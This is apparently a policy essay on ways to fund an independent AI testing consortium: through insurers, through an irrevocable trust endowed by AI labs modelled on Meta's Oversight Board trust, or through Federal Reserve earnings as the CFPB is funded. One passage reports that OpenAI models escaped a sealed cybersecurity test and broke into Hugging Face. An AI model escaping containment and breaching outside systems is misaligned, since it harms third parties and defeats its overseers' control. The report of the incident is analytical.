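In 2023, Frazier was unsure that a market for AI insurance would form. By 2026 a small one existed, but insurers in the much larger market for ordinary business policies were withdrawing from covering AI. Most business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so insurers have generally had to assume that those policies cover it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some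 insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it.

Specialist insurers sell some of the AI coverage that other insurers are dropping. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, paying when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) for up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo entered the market in January 2026 with coverage for lawsuits over generative AI.

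AI labs can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case. Both have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive would be a poor source of money for a consortium because the lab would own the insurer outright.

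Total premiums for AI cover are hard to define. CSIS cites a July 2026 report in which AIUC and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated that more than 90% of insurers' potential losses from AI agents fall under policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it. IIHS can divide its budget among members in proportion to their auto liability premiums because every member reports them. An AI consortium would need another basis, perhaps cyber or general liability premiums, but many of the insurers that collect those are excluding AI from their cover.

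### Why insurers have less to gain from safer AI

Insurers lack data on AI losses, which makes it hard to tell careful AI companies from careless ones and offer the careful ones a discount. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statement, while Anthropic's settlement was more than two million times as large. Trout considers the data problem overstated, since experts can find a live AI system's weaknesses fairly cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. The lack of data might help a consortium, because insurers would pay for information that improves their pricing, as car insurers do. CSIS recommends that the government build an AI incident database, which would be good for safety but would leave a consortium with less to sell.

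Correlated losses are a more serious problem. Insurance pools risks that are mostly independent, so that premiums from the many customers who make no claims in a given year pay for the few who do. If a fault in one AI model harms 10,000 policyholders in the same week, the premiums can't cover the claims. This gives insurers a strong reason in principle to study such faults beforehand, but they can avoid the risk more cheaply by excluding it from their policies. Once they have excluded a harm, they save nothing when research prevents it.

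Policy limits weaken insurers' incentive to fund research even where cover exists. Suppose research would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at one lab from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Society would gain $50 million a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million would gain $1.5 million, or 3 percent of the benefit. An association of insurers with many affected customers would have more at stake, but once losses exceeded its members' capital, a worse catastrophe would cost them nothing extra.

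Trout and Weil both want insurers to play a large role, but they disagree about catastrophic risks. Trout thinks insurers with money at risk would study catastrophes closely, as nuclear insurers did. Weil expects extreme but unlikely disasters to have little effect on premiums, because no insurer could pay for one, and he wants public oversight to remain for those risks. Weil's view fits the AI market better at present, since the nuclear example depends on a liability law that AI does not have.

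### Whether insurers regulate well

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether insurers make their customers safer. In an influential paper, *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often have better information than the government and can use it to set standards, inspect customers and price risk, so in some areas they could regulate better than an agency. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this view greatly overstates what insurers do. Insurers can profit from a risk by pricing it without reducing it. They may also lose customers if they demand costly precautions, and insurance itself makes people less careful (moral hazard).

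Cyber insurance is the best test of how insurance might work for AI, because it also covers a fast-changing technology whose users know more about their own weaknesses than the insurer does. It took about 20 years to become mainstream. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, rarely enforced their own requirements consistently, and reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

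Trout replies that the market has improved recently. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, and the business is profitable. Profitability doesn't show that insurance has made firms more secure, since an insurer can make money despite frequent break-ins if its premiums are high enough. The new requirements are better evidence, but a fall in break-ins among insured firms would be more convincing.

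Cyber insurers never pooled their incident data systematically, according to CSIS, and this may be the more relevant fact for a consortium. IIHS only needs its members to pay for shared research, which is much easier than policing their own customers. Cyber insurers didn't manage the easier task, even though they collected billions of dollars in annual premiums and obviously needed better data.

Insurers may not want the tests they fund to be published. Trout also reports that after a cyberattack, insurers sometimes provide lawyers who keep outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's claims without removing the danger.

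An insurer that covers an AI lab could react the same way to a damaging test result, since the result might help people sue the lab. Car insurers rarely face this conflict because they mainly insure drivers, not the manufacturers whose cars IIHS tests. The closest equivalent in AI would be insurers of the businesses that use AI models. These businesses bear much of the cost when a model fails. OpenAI's standard terms, for instance, generally limit what it owes a customer to the past year's fees.

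### What insurers would and would not study

Insurers would most readily pay to study harms that are common, lead to successful claims, and fit within a policy's limits. Examples include chatbots that give customers wrong information, AI hiring tools that discriminate, and AI agents that expose private data. Some AI-assisted cyberattacks also qualify, since most cyber policies still cover privacy and security breaches that involve AI.

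Insurers would have little reason to study a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, because the damage could exceed any insurer's capital. They would also neglect harms that don't lead to lawsuits, such as users' fading skills or the gradual loss of privacy, both of which Frazier wanted the consortium to monitor. If they excluded AI agents from their policies, research on agents would lose its value to them.

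Research that pays for itself by reducing ordinary claims might also reduce the worst risks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Weil notes that the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind that incident would also matter in a catastrophe. Research on containment and monitoring could plausibly reduce both kinds of risk, but it would help much less with biological misuse, where a model could give dangerous advice without escaping from anything.

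Congress could change insurers' incentives by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, as Weil proposes. Car insurers have a reason to fund research on pedestrian deaths partly because the law requires drivers to insure against hitting pedestrians. A similar law for AI would give insurers a financial stake in preventing harm to outsiders, but only up to the required amount of coverage.

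### Answers to the five questions

Each IIHS member's contribution depends on the institute's budget and the member's share of premiums, so no single insurer sets the total. An AI consortium could use the same formula once its members agreed on which premiums to count.

Any insurer can stop paying by leaving the consortium. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has more than 100 members and can survive most departures, though losing a large insurer would hurt its budget. An AI consortium would be more vulnerable because specialist AI insurers are few and small, and a mainstream insurer that had excluded AI from its policies would have no obvious reason to stay.

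Insurers of businesses that use AI are attractive funders mainly because they would gain very little from lenient tests. Insurers of labs would have mixed motives. A captive or mutual insurer, which is owned by the companies it insures, would bring the labs' own interests onto the board.

Income from insurers would probably grow too slowly to cover the cost of testing AI. IIHS's spending rose from $20.8 million in 2011 to $34.1 million in 2023, or about 4 percent a year, which is enough for crash-testing cars. The cost of testing AI depends on new models, computing power and salaries, and insurers' premiums would not necessarily rise with it.

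Insurer funding holds up well in an ordinary bad year. Program revenue at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which appears to include members' payments, fell by a tenth in 2020 and recovered in 2021, and the institute had enough reserves to run a $4.4 million deficit in 2017. An AI disaster would be much harder to withstand. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. If AI insurers did the same after a disaster, the consortium would lose members just when the need for it had become clear.

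## Funding by a trust that AI labs endow

A donor to an irrevocable trust cannot take back what it has already given, whereas an insurer that leaves the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety soon stops paying. Frazier's model is the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board. That trust has been irrevocable since 2019, but in 2026 Meta was discussing whether to let the money run out.

### How an irrevocable trust works

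The giver, called the settlor, signs an agreement that makes the trustees the legal owners of the money and states its purpose. The agreement's distribution rules determine who can order a payment, to whom and for what.

Under the Oversight Board's trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), last amended in December 2025, a corporate trustee, which must be a large bank or trust company, holds and invests the money. Three to six individual trustees decide how to spend it, and they can spend the original capital as well as the income from it. They also manage the company that runs the Board, and the corporate trustee pays that company only when they direct it to.

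The purpose clause limits what the trustees can pay for. The Oversight Board trust exists to support independent review of content decisions on "one or more online platforms", so its work need not be confined to Meta. A consortium's founders would have to word their clause carefully. "Testing AI models and publishing the results" would give trustees grounds to refuse a lab that wanted its results kept private, while "promoting AI safety" would let them fund almost anything. The clause is hard to change later, because Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows changes to a trust's purpose only by the routes the statute sets out.

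Who can sue if trustees ignore the purpose is less clear. In a family trust the beneficiaries can, but a trust for a purpose may have no beneficiaries. Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019) gives the right to a person the trust appoints or, if there is none, a person the state's Court of Chancery appoints. Delaware changed this statute in 2025, according to Northern Trust. A newer version on Counsel Stack adds that receiving money from the trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. A consortium funded by such a trust might therefore have no right to sue trustees who withheld its money, so its founders should write that right into the agreement.

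The labs could also set up a charitable trust, since Delaware counts scientific and educational purposes as charitable. State attorneys general generally enforce charitable trusts, which would add oversight but also give an elected official some influence over the consortium.

Lawsuits probably protect a trust better against theft than against timid trustees. The Oversight Board's trustees are liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference to the trust's purpose, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Nor could a lawsuit force Meta to keep adding money to the trust, because the agreement requires no further contributions from anyone, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust can't.

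### Endowments and funds that run down

An endowment spends only its investment returns and keeps its capital. The capital it needs is

capital = yearly cost ÷ payout rate

The payout rate is the share of the capital that the fund can spend each year and still keep up with rising costs. It is roughly the investment return minus the growth in costs. If investments earn 7 percent and costs rise 3 percent a year, the fund can pay out 4 percent, so a body that costs $10 million a year needs $250 million. If costs rise 5 percent a year, the payout rate drops to 2 percent and the body needs $500 million. If costs rise as fast as the investments, no endowment is big enough. This is a serious problem for AI testing, where spending on computing power and salaries could easily rise faster than inflation.

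A fund that spends its capital needs much less money at the start. To make payments at the end of each year for a fixed number of years, it needs their present value:

capital = yearly cost × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) ÷ *r*

Here *r* is the yearly return after allowing for rising costs, and *n* is the number of years. At a 4 percent return, paying out $10 million a year for six years requires about $52 million today, roughly a fifth of what the endowment requires.

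After six years, though, the body has to ask for more money, which gives the donor its influence back. The donor can decline to renew without breaking a promise or objecting to any finding. The staff know when the money runs out, and a director with a result that damages the donor in year five would find it hard to ignore the need for funding in year seven.

Even so, a fund like this is safer than an annual donation. If a report in year two angers the donor, the body still has four years of money while it looks for another funder. The labs could strengthen the fund by signing a contract, which the trustees could enforce in court, to keep enough money in the trust at all times to cover, say, five years of costs.

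### What Meta has paid

Meta chose to finance its Oversight Board from a fund that runs down. According to the board, Meta announced $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the second sum as a three-year commitment, which averages $50 million a year.

Accounts of the next payment differ. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) mentions "a contribution of $30 million" that would fund operations through 2027. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, citing a blog post from the Board, reports at least $30 million a year for three years. The additional $13 million came in May 2026. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional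 Funding* that this money would secure operations through 2028.

The trust could carry unspent money forward, so these sums are not annual budgets, but the Board was shrinking. It told some employees that their jobs were at risk, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*. The Board also acknowledged "targeted budget cuts" in its report on 2024.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. The May payment doesn't contradict this report, because Carozza's announcement included no commitment beyond 2028.

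Meta may not have meant to punish the Board, since a donor can admire a body and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Platformer attributed the discussions to shifting priorities and budget pressure while Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that Meta had dismantled much of its content moderation that year. Two weeks before Platformer's story, Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, had praised the Board on Meta's behalf as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight".

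Meta's commitments add up to $323 million, using the lower figure for 2024. If all of it had gone into an endowment with a 4 percent payout, the Board would have about $13 million a year indefinitely, as much as Meta added in 2026. The Board would have had to start much smaller, but its survival after 2028 would not depend on Meta.

### The powers Meta kept

The agreement lists 15 provisions under which the trustees can't act without Meta's consent. They need it to amend the agreement, adopt an investment plan, form a new company or move money to another trust. This could matter soon, because Platformer reported that one option was for the trust to break with Meta and create an entity to do similar work for other platforms. The purpose clause seems to permit that, but the trustees would apparently need Meta's consent to set the entity up.

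Meta also appoints the individual trustees and picks their chair, who breaks ties. Trustees first serve two years, then renewable three-year terms. Meta can direct a trustee to resign without cause during the last six months of any term and during a window near the start of a renewed term. The December 2025 amendment appears to have extended the window near the start from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can direct a trustee to resign without cause during 18 of the 36 months in a renewed term. The trustees can recommend that Meta provide more money, but Meta may ignore the recommendation "in its sole and absolute discretion".

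Another provision lets Meta take any of the trust's assets in exchange for property of equal value. Its purpose is to make Meta the owner of the assets for tax purposes, so that Meta pays tax on their income. The trustees must check that the values match, but the provision doesn't rule out swapping the trust's cash for Meta shares, which the trustees would then apparently need Meta's consent to sell.

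AI labs could copy the trust without copying these powers. The agreement allows Meta to release any of its powers permanently or assign them to somebody else, and the labs could do so on the first day. They should keep Meta's rule that the settlor gets nothing back if the trust fails. In Meta's trust, any remaining money must go to organizations that protect free expression, although Meta helps choose them.

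### Whether the Board rules against Meta

The Board often criticizes Meta, which funds it. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for "hastily" dismantling its US fact-checking program. In March 2026 it warned that replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users could cause real harm in conflict zones and repressive countries, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. The opinion, which Meta had requested, did not tell the company to halt the plan. In October, five months after the $13 million, the Board criticized Meta for removing posts linked to the "No Kings" protests against Trump and to Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, as Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

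Meta acts on at least some of the Board's decisions and recommendations. The decisions on individual posts are binding, and Meta must respond publicly to the broader recommendations within 60 days. Of the 317 recommendations that the Board counted from 2021 on, 74 percent were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. The last category inflates the figure because it requires no change.

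So there is little sign that Meta's money bought friendly rulings. Meta has more control over which questions reach the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and Platformer's sources said that referrals had slowed by 2026. The Board can also choose from users' appeals, which numbered more than 558,000 in 2024, so it won't run out of cases. Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work* (2025) reports that the Board nevertheless admitted to "frustrations" with its arm's-length role in a review of its first five years.

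An AI consortium would have no equivalent of users' appeals. It would depend on labs for access to unreleased models, and a lab could pay its full share and still give evaluators an old version of a model or only three days for testing. A finding that delays a new model could also cost a lab a great deal, while restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing. The Board's record is encouraging, but it is therefore only weak evidence of how a consortium funded by labs would behave under such pressure.

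### Car exhaust and cigarettes

Two research bodies that industries paid for offer a better comparison, because their findings threatened the industries' main products.

The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies how vehicle emissions affect people's health. It is set up to get half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from makers of vehicles and engines. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in that work, reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of which side they favor.

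In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute had a new team reanalyze the data, and in 2000 it reported that the original findings largely held up, even though this was bad news for the carmakers paying half the bill.

In 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, tobacco companies created the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised in a newspaper advertisement to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The council had outside scientists on its advisory board and gave grants to respectable universities, but much of the money went to general research on disease that did little to settle whether smoking was dangerous. Industry lawyers also picked "special projects" that bypassed the ordinary scientific review. The council closed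 after the companies' 1998 legal settlements with US states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had used it in a long campaign to deceive the public.

The council had steady funding for more than four decades and employed many qualified people, so neither money nor talent explains the difference. Every company that funded it stood to lose from the same finding, and the companies' lawyers could influence which questions it studied. The Health Effects Institute had one funder that wanted to know whether exhaust was harmful and another that hoped it wasn't, and its reviewers had no stake in defending the studies they reviewed.

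A trust endowed by AI labs alone would be funded entirely by industry, as the tobacco council was, but the labs, unlike the tobacco companies, could not stop paying once they had endowed it. Adding a public funder would make the consortium more like the Health Effects Institute, but the EPA's half of the institute's funding depends on appropriations and on an administration willing to spend them. If the public money stopped, carmakers would become the institute's main funders even if they paid no more than before. A rule capping industry's share at half would prevent this, but the consortium would then lose two dollars for every dollar the government cut.

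### What AI labs have given so far

The labs have already given a small amount of money together. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas later wanted to turn into a self-regulatory organization, announced an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists pledged a little over $10 million to start it. An endowment of $10 million with a 4 percent payout would produce $400,000 a year, less than half of what Thomas thinks one top engineer costs.

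The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made a far larger pledge in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", by which it meant protecting society from the risks of AI. It announced no timetable and no split between the two causes. One percent of the pledge, paid into an irrevocable trust, would endow a body that costs $10 million a year. But until the foundation pays, it can choose the date, the recipient and the conditions, so an unpaid pledge gives it the same influence as a donor whose fund is about to run out.

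The foundation's wealth also consisted mainly of its stake in OpenAI, then about 26 percent of the company and worth around $130 billion. If the foundation endowed a consortium, a harsh report on OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the foundation's remaining assets.

### Several labs, one trust

Meta funded its trust alone. If several labs endowed one together, each would be better off if the others paid. If customers and politicians trust AI more because a consortium tests it, a lab that contributed nothing benefits too. The labs could divide the cost by revenue or by computing power used, as car insurers divide their institute's budget by premiums, but no formula binds a company that refuses to sign. Britain relied for years on donations from gambling firms to pay for research and treatment, before it made payment compulsory in 2025.

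Labs that appear after an endowment is funded are hard to charge fairly. Suppose four labs give $62.5 million each, for a total of $250 million, and a fifth lab of the same size appears three years later. An equal share would then be $50 million. If the new lab pays that, each founder has overpaid by $12.5 million. An irrevocable trust can't refund the money, but it could credit it against later gifts. If the new lab pays nothing, the founders have subsidized a competitor. If the founders make payment a condition of having models tested, a startup might be unable to afford the tests that its customers demand.

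Labs might prefer to give shares, since they have more equity than spare cash. A consortium that held a lab's shares would lose money whenever it published something alarming about that lab. Selling the shares at once and buying a broad mix of investments would solve this, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the company may have to approve the buyer. The safest rule would be to accept shares only if an outside manager could sell them on a fixed schedule, without consulting the consortium or the lab.

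Antitrust law limits what the labs can decide together. Competitors may generally pay for joint research, and if they notify the government about the venture, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages they risk. But agreeing to delay releases or to shut out a rival could be illegal, even if the stated reason is safety.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting it. A trust lowers this antitrust risk if independent trustees make the decisions and the labs have no occasion to discuss their plans with one another. Some risk remains because the labs still have to negotiate the size of their gifts and the wording of the purpose clause.

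### How a trust answers the five questions

The labs set the size of an endowment once, when they create the trust and before they know what the consortium will find. After that, investment returns determine the trust's income. A fund that runs down has to be renewed, and the labs set the amount again each time, knowing what the consortium has published about them.

No donor can stop an endowment's payments, whereas a donor can end a fund that needs regular contributions by not giving again. But an endowment's trustees can delay or reduce its payments, so it matters a lot whether labs appoint the trustees.

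The labs that endow the trust would all gain from lenient tests of their own models. An endowment takes away a lab's easiest way to press for leniency, though the lab could still offer the evaluators jobs or restrict their access to its models. An insurer that covers businesses using AI has much less to gain from lenient tests, so it is the better funder in this respect.

A trust's income depends on financial markets, not on the number of models that need testing. If the trust held shares in AI companies, its income would grow with the industry, but the conflict of interest would be too serious. If costs grew by more than the payout rate allows for, the consortium would again have to ask the labs for money.

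An endowment can reduce how much its payout falls in a bad year on the stock market by spending a share of its average value over several years. If a $250 million endowment falls to $175 million, a 4 percent payout drops from $10 million to $7 million, but a payout based on a three-year average drops only to $9 million. A lab's bankruptcy would not affect money it had already given, unless the trust still held the lab's shares.

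## Funding through the Federal Reserve

Frazier's third suggestion was to let the consortium draw on the Federal Reserve's income, which comes mostly from investments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been funded this way since 2010. Congress cannot end such funding merely by failing to pass a budget, and the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's arrangement in 2024. In 2025, though, the CFPB got an acting director who did not want the money. He requested more only after a court ruled against him.

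### Two meanings of Federal Reserve funding

"Funded by the Federal Reserve" can mean that the central bank covers its own expenses. Its 12 regional Reserve Banks earn interest on the securities they own and collect fees for services to private banks. The Board of Governors charges the Reserve Banks, and the law does not limit this charge to any particular part of their income.

Frazier meant a separate body funded from the central bank's income. Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. The CFPB is legally a bureau of the Federal Reserve System, but the Federal Reserve has no control over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), and the two share only an inspector general. The CFPB's director decides how much money the bureau needs, and the Federal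 Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap set by statute.

The Board of Governors sets its own budget and collects the money, while the CFPB depends on Congress to set its funding cap and on a presidential appointee to request the money. An AI consortium would be in the CFPB's weaker position. No other federal financial regulator has this arrangement, and those funded outside annual appropriations generally charge the firms they oversee or use investment income.

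### The formula and the amounts

The yearly cap follows a formula:

cap = percentage × $4.98 billion × growth in employment costs since fiscal 2013

The $4.98 billion is the Federal Reserve's operating spending in 2009. The Federal Reserve published that figure before Congress passed Dodd-Frank, so its later spending and profits don't change the cap. The growth factor follows the pay and benefits of state and local government workers. By fiscal 2025 it had reached about 1.38, so the cap was $823 million at 12 percent and $446 million at the 6.5 percent that Congress substituted in July 2025.

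| Fiscal year | Percentage | Cap | Director's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 | $498 million | $161 million |
| 2013 | 12 | $598 million | $518 million |
| 2024 | 12 | $785 million | $729 million |
| 2025 | 12, then 6.5 | $823 million, then $446 million | $494 million |
| 2026 | 6.5 | about $467 million | $272.5 million |

(The 2025 requests exceed the final cap because the director made them before Congress cut it.)

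The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding each quarter by writing to the chair of the Federal Reserve. The bureau can keep whatever it doesn't spend, and the statute bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers. It also exempts the money from apportionment, the process by which the White House budget office releases funds to agencies in stages. That exemption became less useful in 2025, when the head of the budget office also took charge of the bureau.

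CFPB directors may also set the bureau's pay scales. In 2024 the median pay grade at the bureau in Washington was about $29,000 above the median on the ordinary civil service scale. The higher pay partly answers Mark Thomas's complaint about civil service pay, but it is still far below what he thinks a top AI engineer costs.

### The Supreme Court's 2024 decision

The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Trade associations for payday lenders and other credit businesses argued that the CFPB's funding broke this rule, and a federal appeals court agreed. The court reasoned that both chambers of Congress must periodically approve an agency's funding, so that either chamber can block the funding by doing nothing.

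In May 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The CFPB's statute specifies a source, "the combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System", and the purposes are the bureau's legal duties.

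The majority relied heavily on early practice. The First Congress often granted "sums not exceeding" a stated amount and left the executive to decide how much to spend. It also let the Customs Service and the Post Office pay for themselves indefinitely out of the money they collected. The majority therefore rejected the objections that the CFPB chooses its own funding amount and that its funding never expires.

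The associations had also warned that Congress could fund every civilian agency this way, which would free the executive from any real fiscal check. The majority replied that the Appropriations Clause is only one part of Congress's power over money, and that the associations had no defensible argument for reading more into the clause.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the clause demands much more. He wrote that Parliament had won control of spending only after centuries of struggle with the crown, and that the framers of the Constitution wanted to protect that victory. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Upholds Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* quotes his view that the clause gives Congress a duty to control spending "that it cannot sign away". He complained that the decision had turned the clause into "a minor vestige".

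The Harvard Law Review's *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Ass'n of America* (2024) points out that all nine justices nominally examined text, history and tradition. They disagreed, however, about how much weight each deserved.

The majority's test is easy to pass. A statute would pass if it let a federal AI testing agency draw up to $100 million a year from the Federal Reserve to test models and publish the results, because it would specify a source, a purpose and a cap. The case doesn't establish that Congress could give a private consortium the same right, because the CFPB is a government agency. Alito's objection still has some force as a political argument. The Senate confirms the CFPB's director, and Congress questions the director at hearings twice a year and receives annual audits, but none of these lets Congress withhold the next year's money.

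### How the bureau's requests stopped

President Trump dismissed the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and made Russell Vought, the head of the White House budget office, acting director. Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. On 8 February Vought told the Federal Reserve that he would request nothing more that year because the bureau's reserves were "excessive".

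Mick Mulvaney, an acting director during Trump's first term, set a precedent by requesting nothing for one quarter of fiscal 2018, and the bureau's reserves fell by $120 million that year. Vought went much longer without requesting money, and the reserves fell from about $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September.

Meanwhile, Congress cut the cap to 6.5 percent. The House had wanted a limit of $249 million, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first proposed a cap of zero. He reportedly had to drop that proposal because it broke a Senate rule on what a budget reconciliation bill may contain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025).

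A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but it deals with taxes, the debt limit and spending that continues without a yearly vote. That spending includes the CFPB's standing draw on the Federal Reserve, but generally not an ordinary agency's annual appropriation. The draw therefore protected the bureau from the yearly budget but also let its opponents cut its funding quickly and permanently as soon as they held both chambers and the presidency.

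In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave Vought a legal reason to continue requesting no money. It concluded that "combined earnings" means profits, and the Federal Reserve had none. The Fed had made a profit every year from its opening in 1914 until 2022, but its costs had since exceeded its revenue. In 2024 it paid about $68 billion more in interest than it received.

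The Justice Department told the courts that the bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Signals CFPB Funding May Lapse in Early 2026* (2025). Vought wrote to Trump and congressional appropriators that he could not legally request more.

### The case for reading "earnings" as profits

The best argument for this reading, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025) sets out at length, turns on three similar terms. An older statute uses "net earnings" for what the Federal Reserve has left after its necessary expenses. Dodd-Frank uses "revenues" in several other places. If Congress chose its words carefully, then "earnings" ought to mean something different from both. The Office found a middle amount in the way banks keep their accounts, where the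 interest paid to depositors plays the same role as a shop's cost of buying stock:

earnings = revenues − interest paid

net earnings = earnings − operating expenses

The drafting history supports this argument. An early House bill would have given the bureau a fixed share of the Federal Reserve's total expenses, without specifying which part of its income should pay for it. Congress instead specified "combined earnings", a limit it has never placed on the Board of Governors' own charge. The Federal Reserve made about $57 billion in 2009, so legislators may have assumed its profits were a safe source and never considered what would happen if they vanished.

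This is a respectable argument, but I think a simpler explanation of the wording is that "earnings" means the gross amount and "net earnings" means what remains after costs. Dodd-Frank uses "revenues" when discussing other subjects, such as a financial company's income from particular activities, so those passages are weak evidence about the Federal Reserve.

Past practice also counts against the Office's new reading. The Federal Reserve kept paying the CFPB while running losses, and in 2024 the bureau's lawyers argued that "earnings" meant revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Face More Pushback on CFPB Funding Argument* (2025) reports that former Federal Reserve officials also opposed the new reading.

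The consequences are hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025) argued that the bureau would have no funding in any year when the Federal Reserve made no profit, because the statute doesn't provide for appropriations as a substitute. The Office of Legal Counsel said the director should report the problem to Congress and ask for money. Congress could provide it, but the bureau would then depend on the appropriations process that Dodd-Frank had kept it out of.

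### Three rulings and three small requests

Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington was handling a lawsuit by the bureau's staff union and had blocked mass layoffs there in March 2025. On 30 December she rejected the profits reading and held that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns before expenses. Judge Edward Davila in California reached the same conclusion in March 2026, and Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon did so on 25 September, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026).

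Aiken noted that the Office had deducted only interest, although the Federal Reserve has other expenses. She also objected that the Office's reading would make the bureau's budget depend on interest rates. By then the Federal Reserve had returned to profit, but she decided the case anyway because the losses could recur.

Unlike the other two judges, Aiken also held that Vought had violated the constitutional separation of powers by using a mistaken reading of the statute to withhold money that Congress had provided. This was the first constitutional ruling in the dispute, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). She annulled his decisions but issued no order about funding for fiscal 2026, which had five days left.

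The government did not appeal any of the three funding decisions, according to National Law Review. It appealed Jackson's order on layoffs, but the appeals court in Washington upheld that order in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The court left Jackson to review a newer plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. No appeals court appears to have ruled on what "combined earnings" means, so a future director could still try to take the question to a higher court.

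After Jackson's December ruling, Vought requested $145 million in January 2026, $75.8 million in March and $51.7 million in July. The requests totaled $272.5 million, less than 60 percent of the year's cap. In the July letter, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) told the Federal Reserve that he had chosen the amount to comply with the court and that he believed the bureau could manage with "a significantly smaller budget".

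Four quarters at the July amount would total about $207 million, less than the $249 million limit that the House passed and the Senate declined to adopt. The acting director was able to request this little even while under a court order to keep the bureau running.

### What the design protected and what it left open

For 15 years the standing draw kept the bureau out of annual appropriations, as its architects intended. In 2011 the bureau's opponents introduced a bill to move it there. They tried repeatedly afterwards, and the House passed one such bill during Trump's first term, but none became law. Attempts to attach conditions to other agencies' spending bills rarely worked either.

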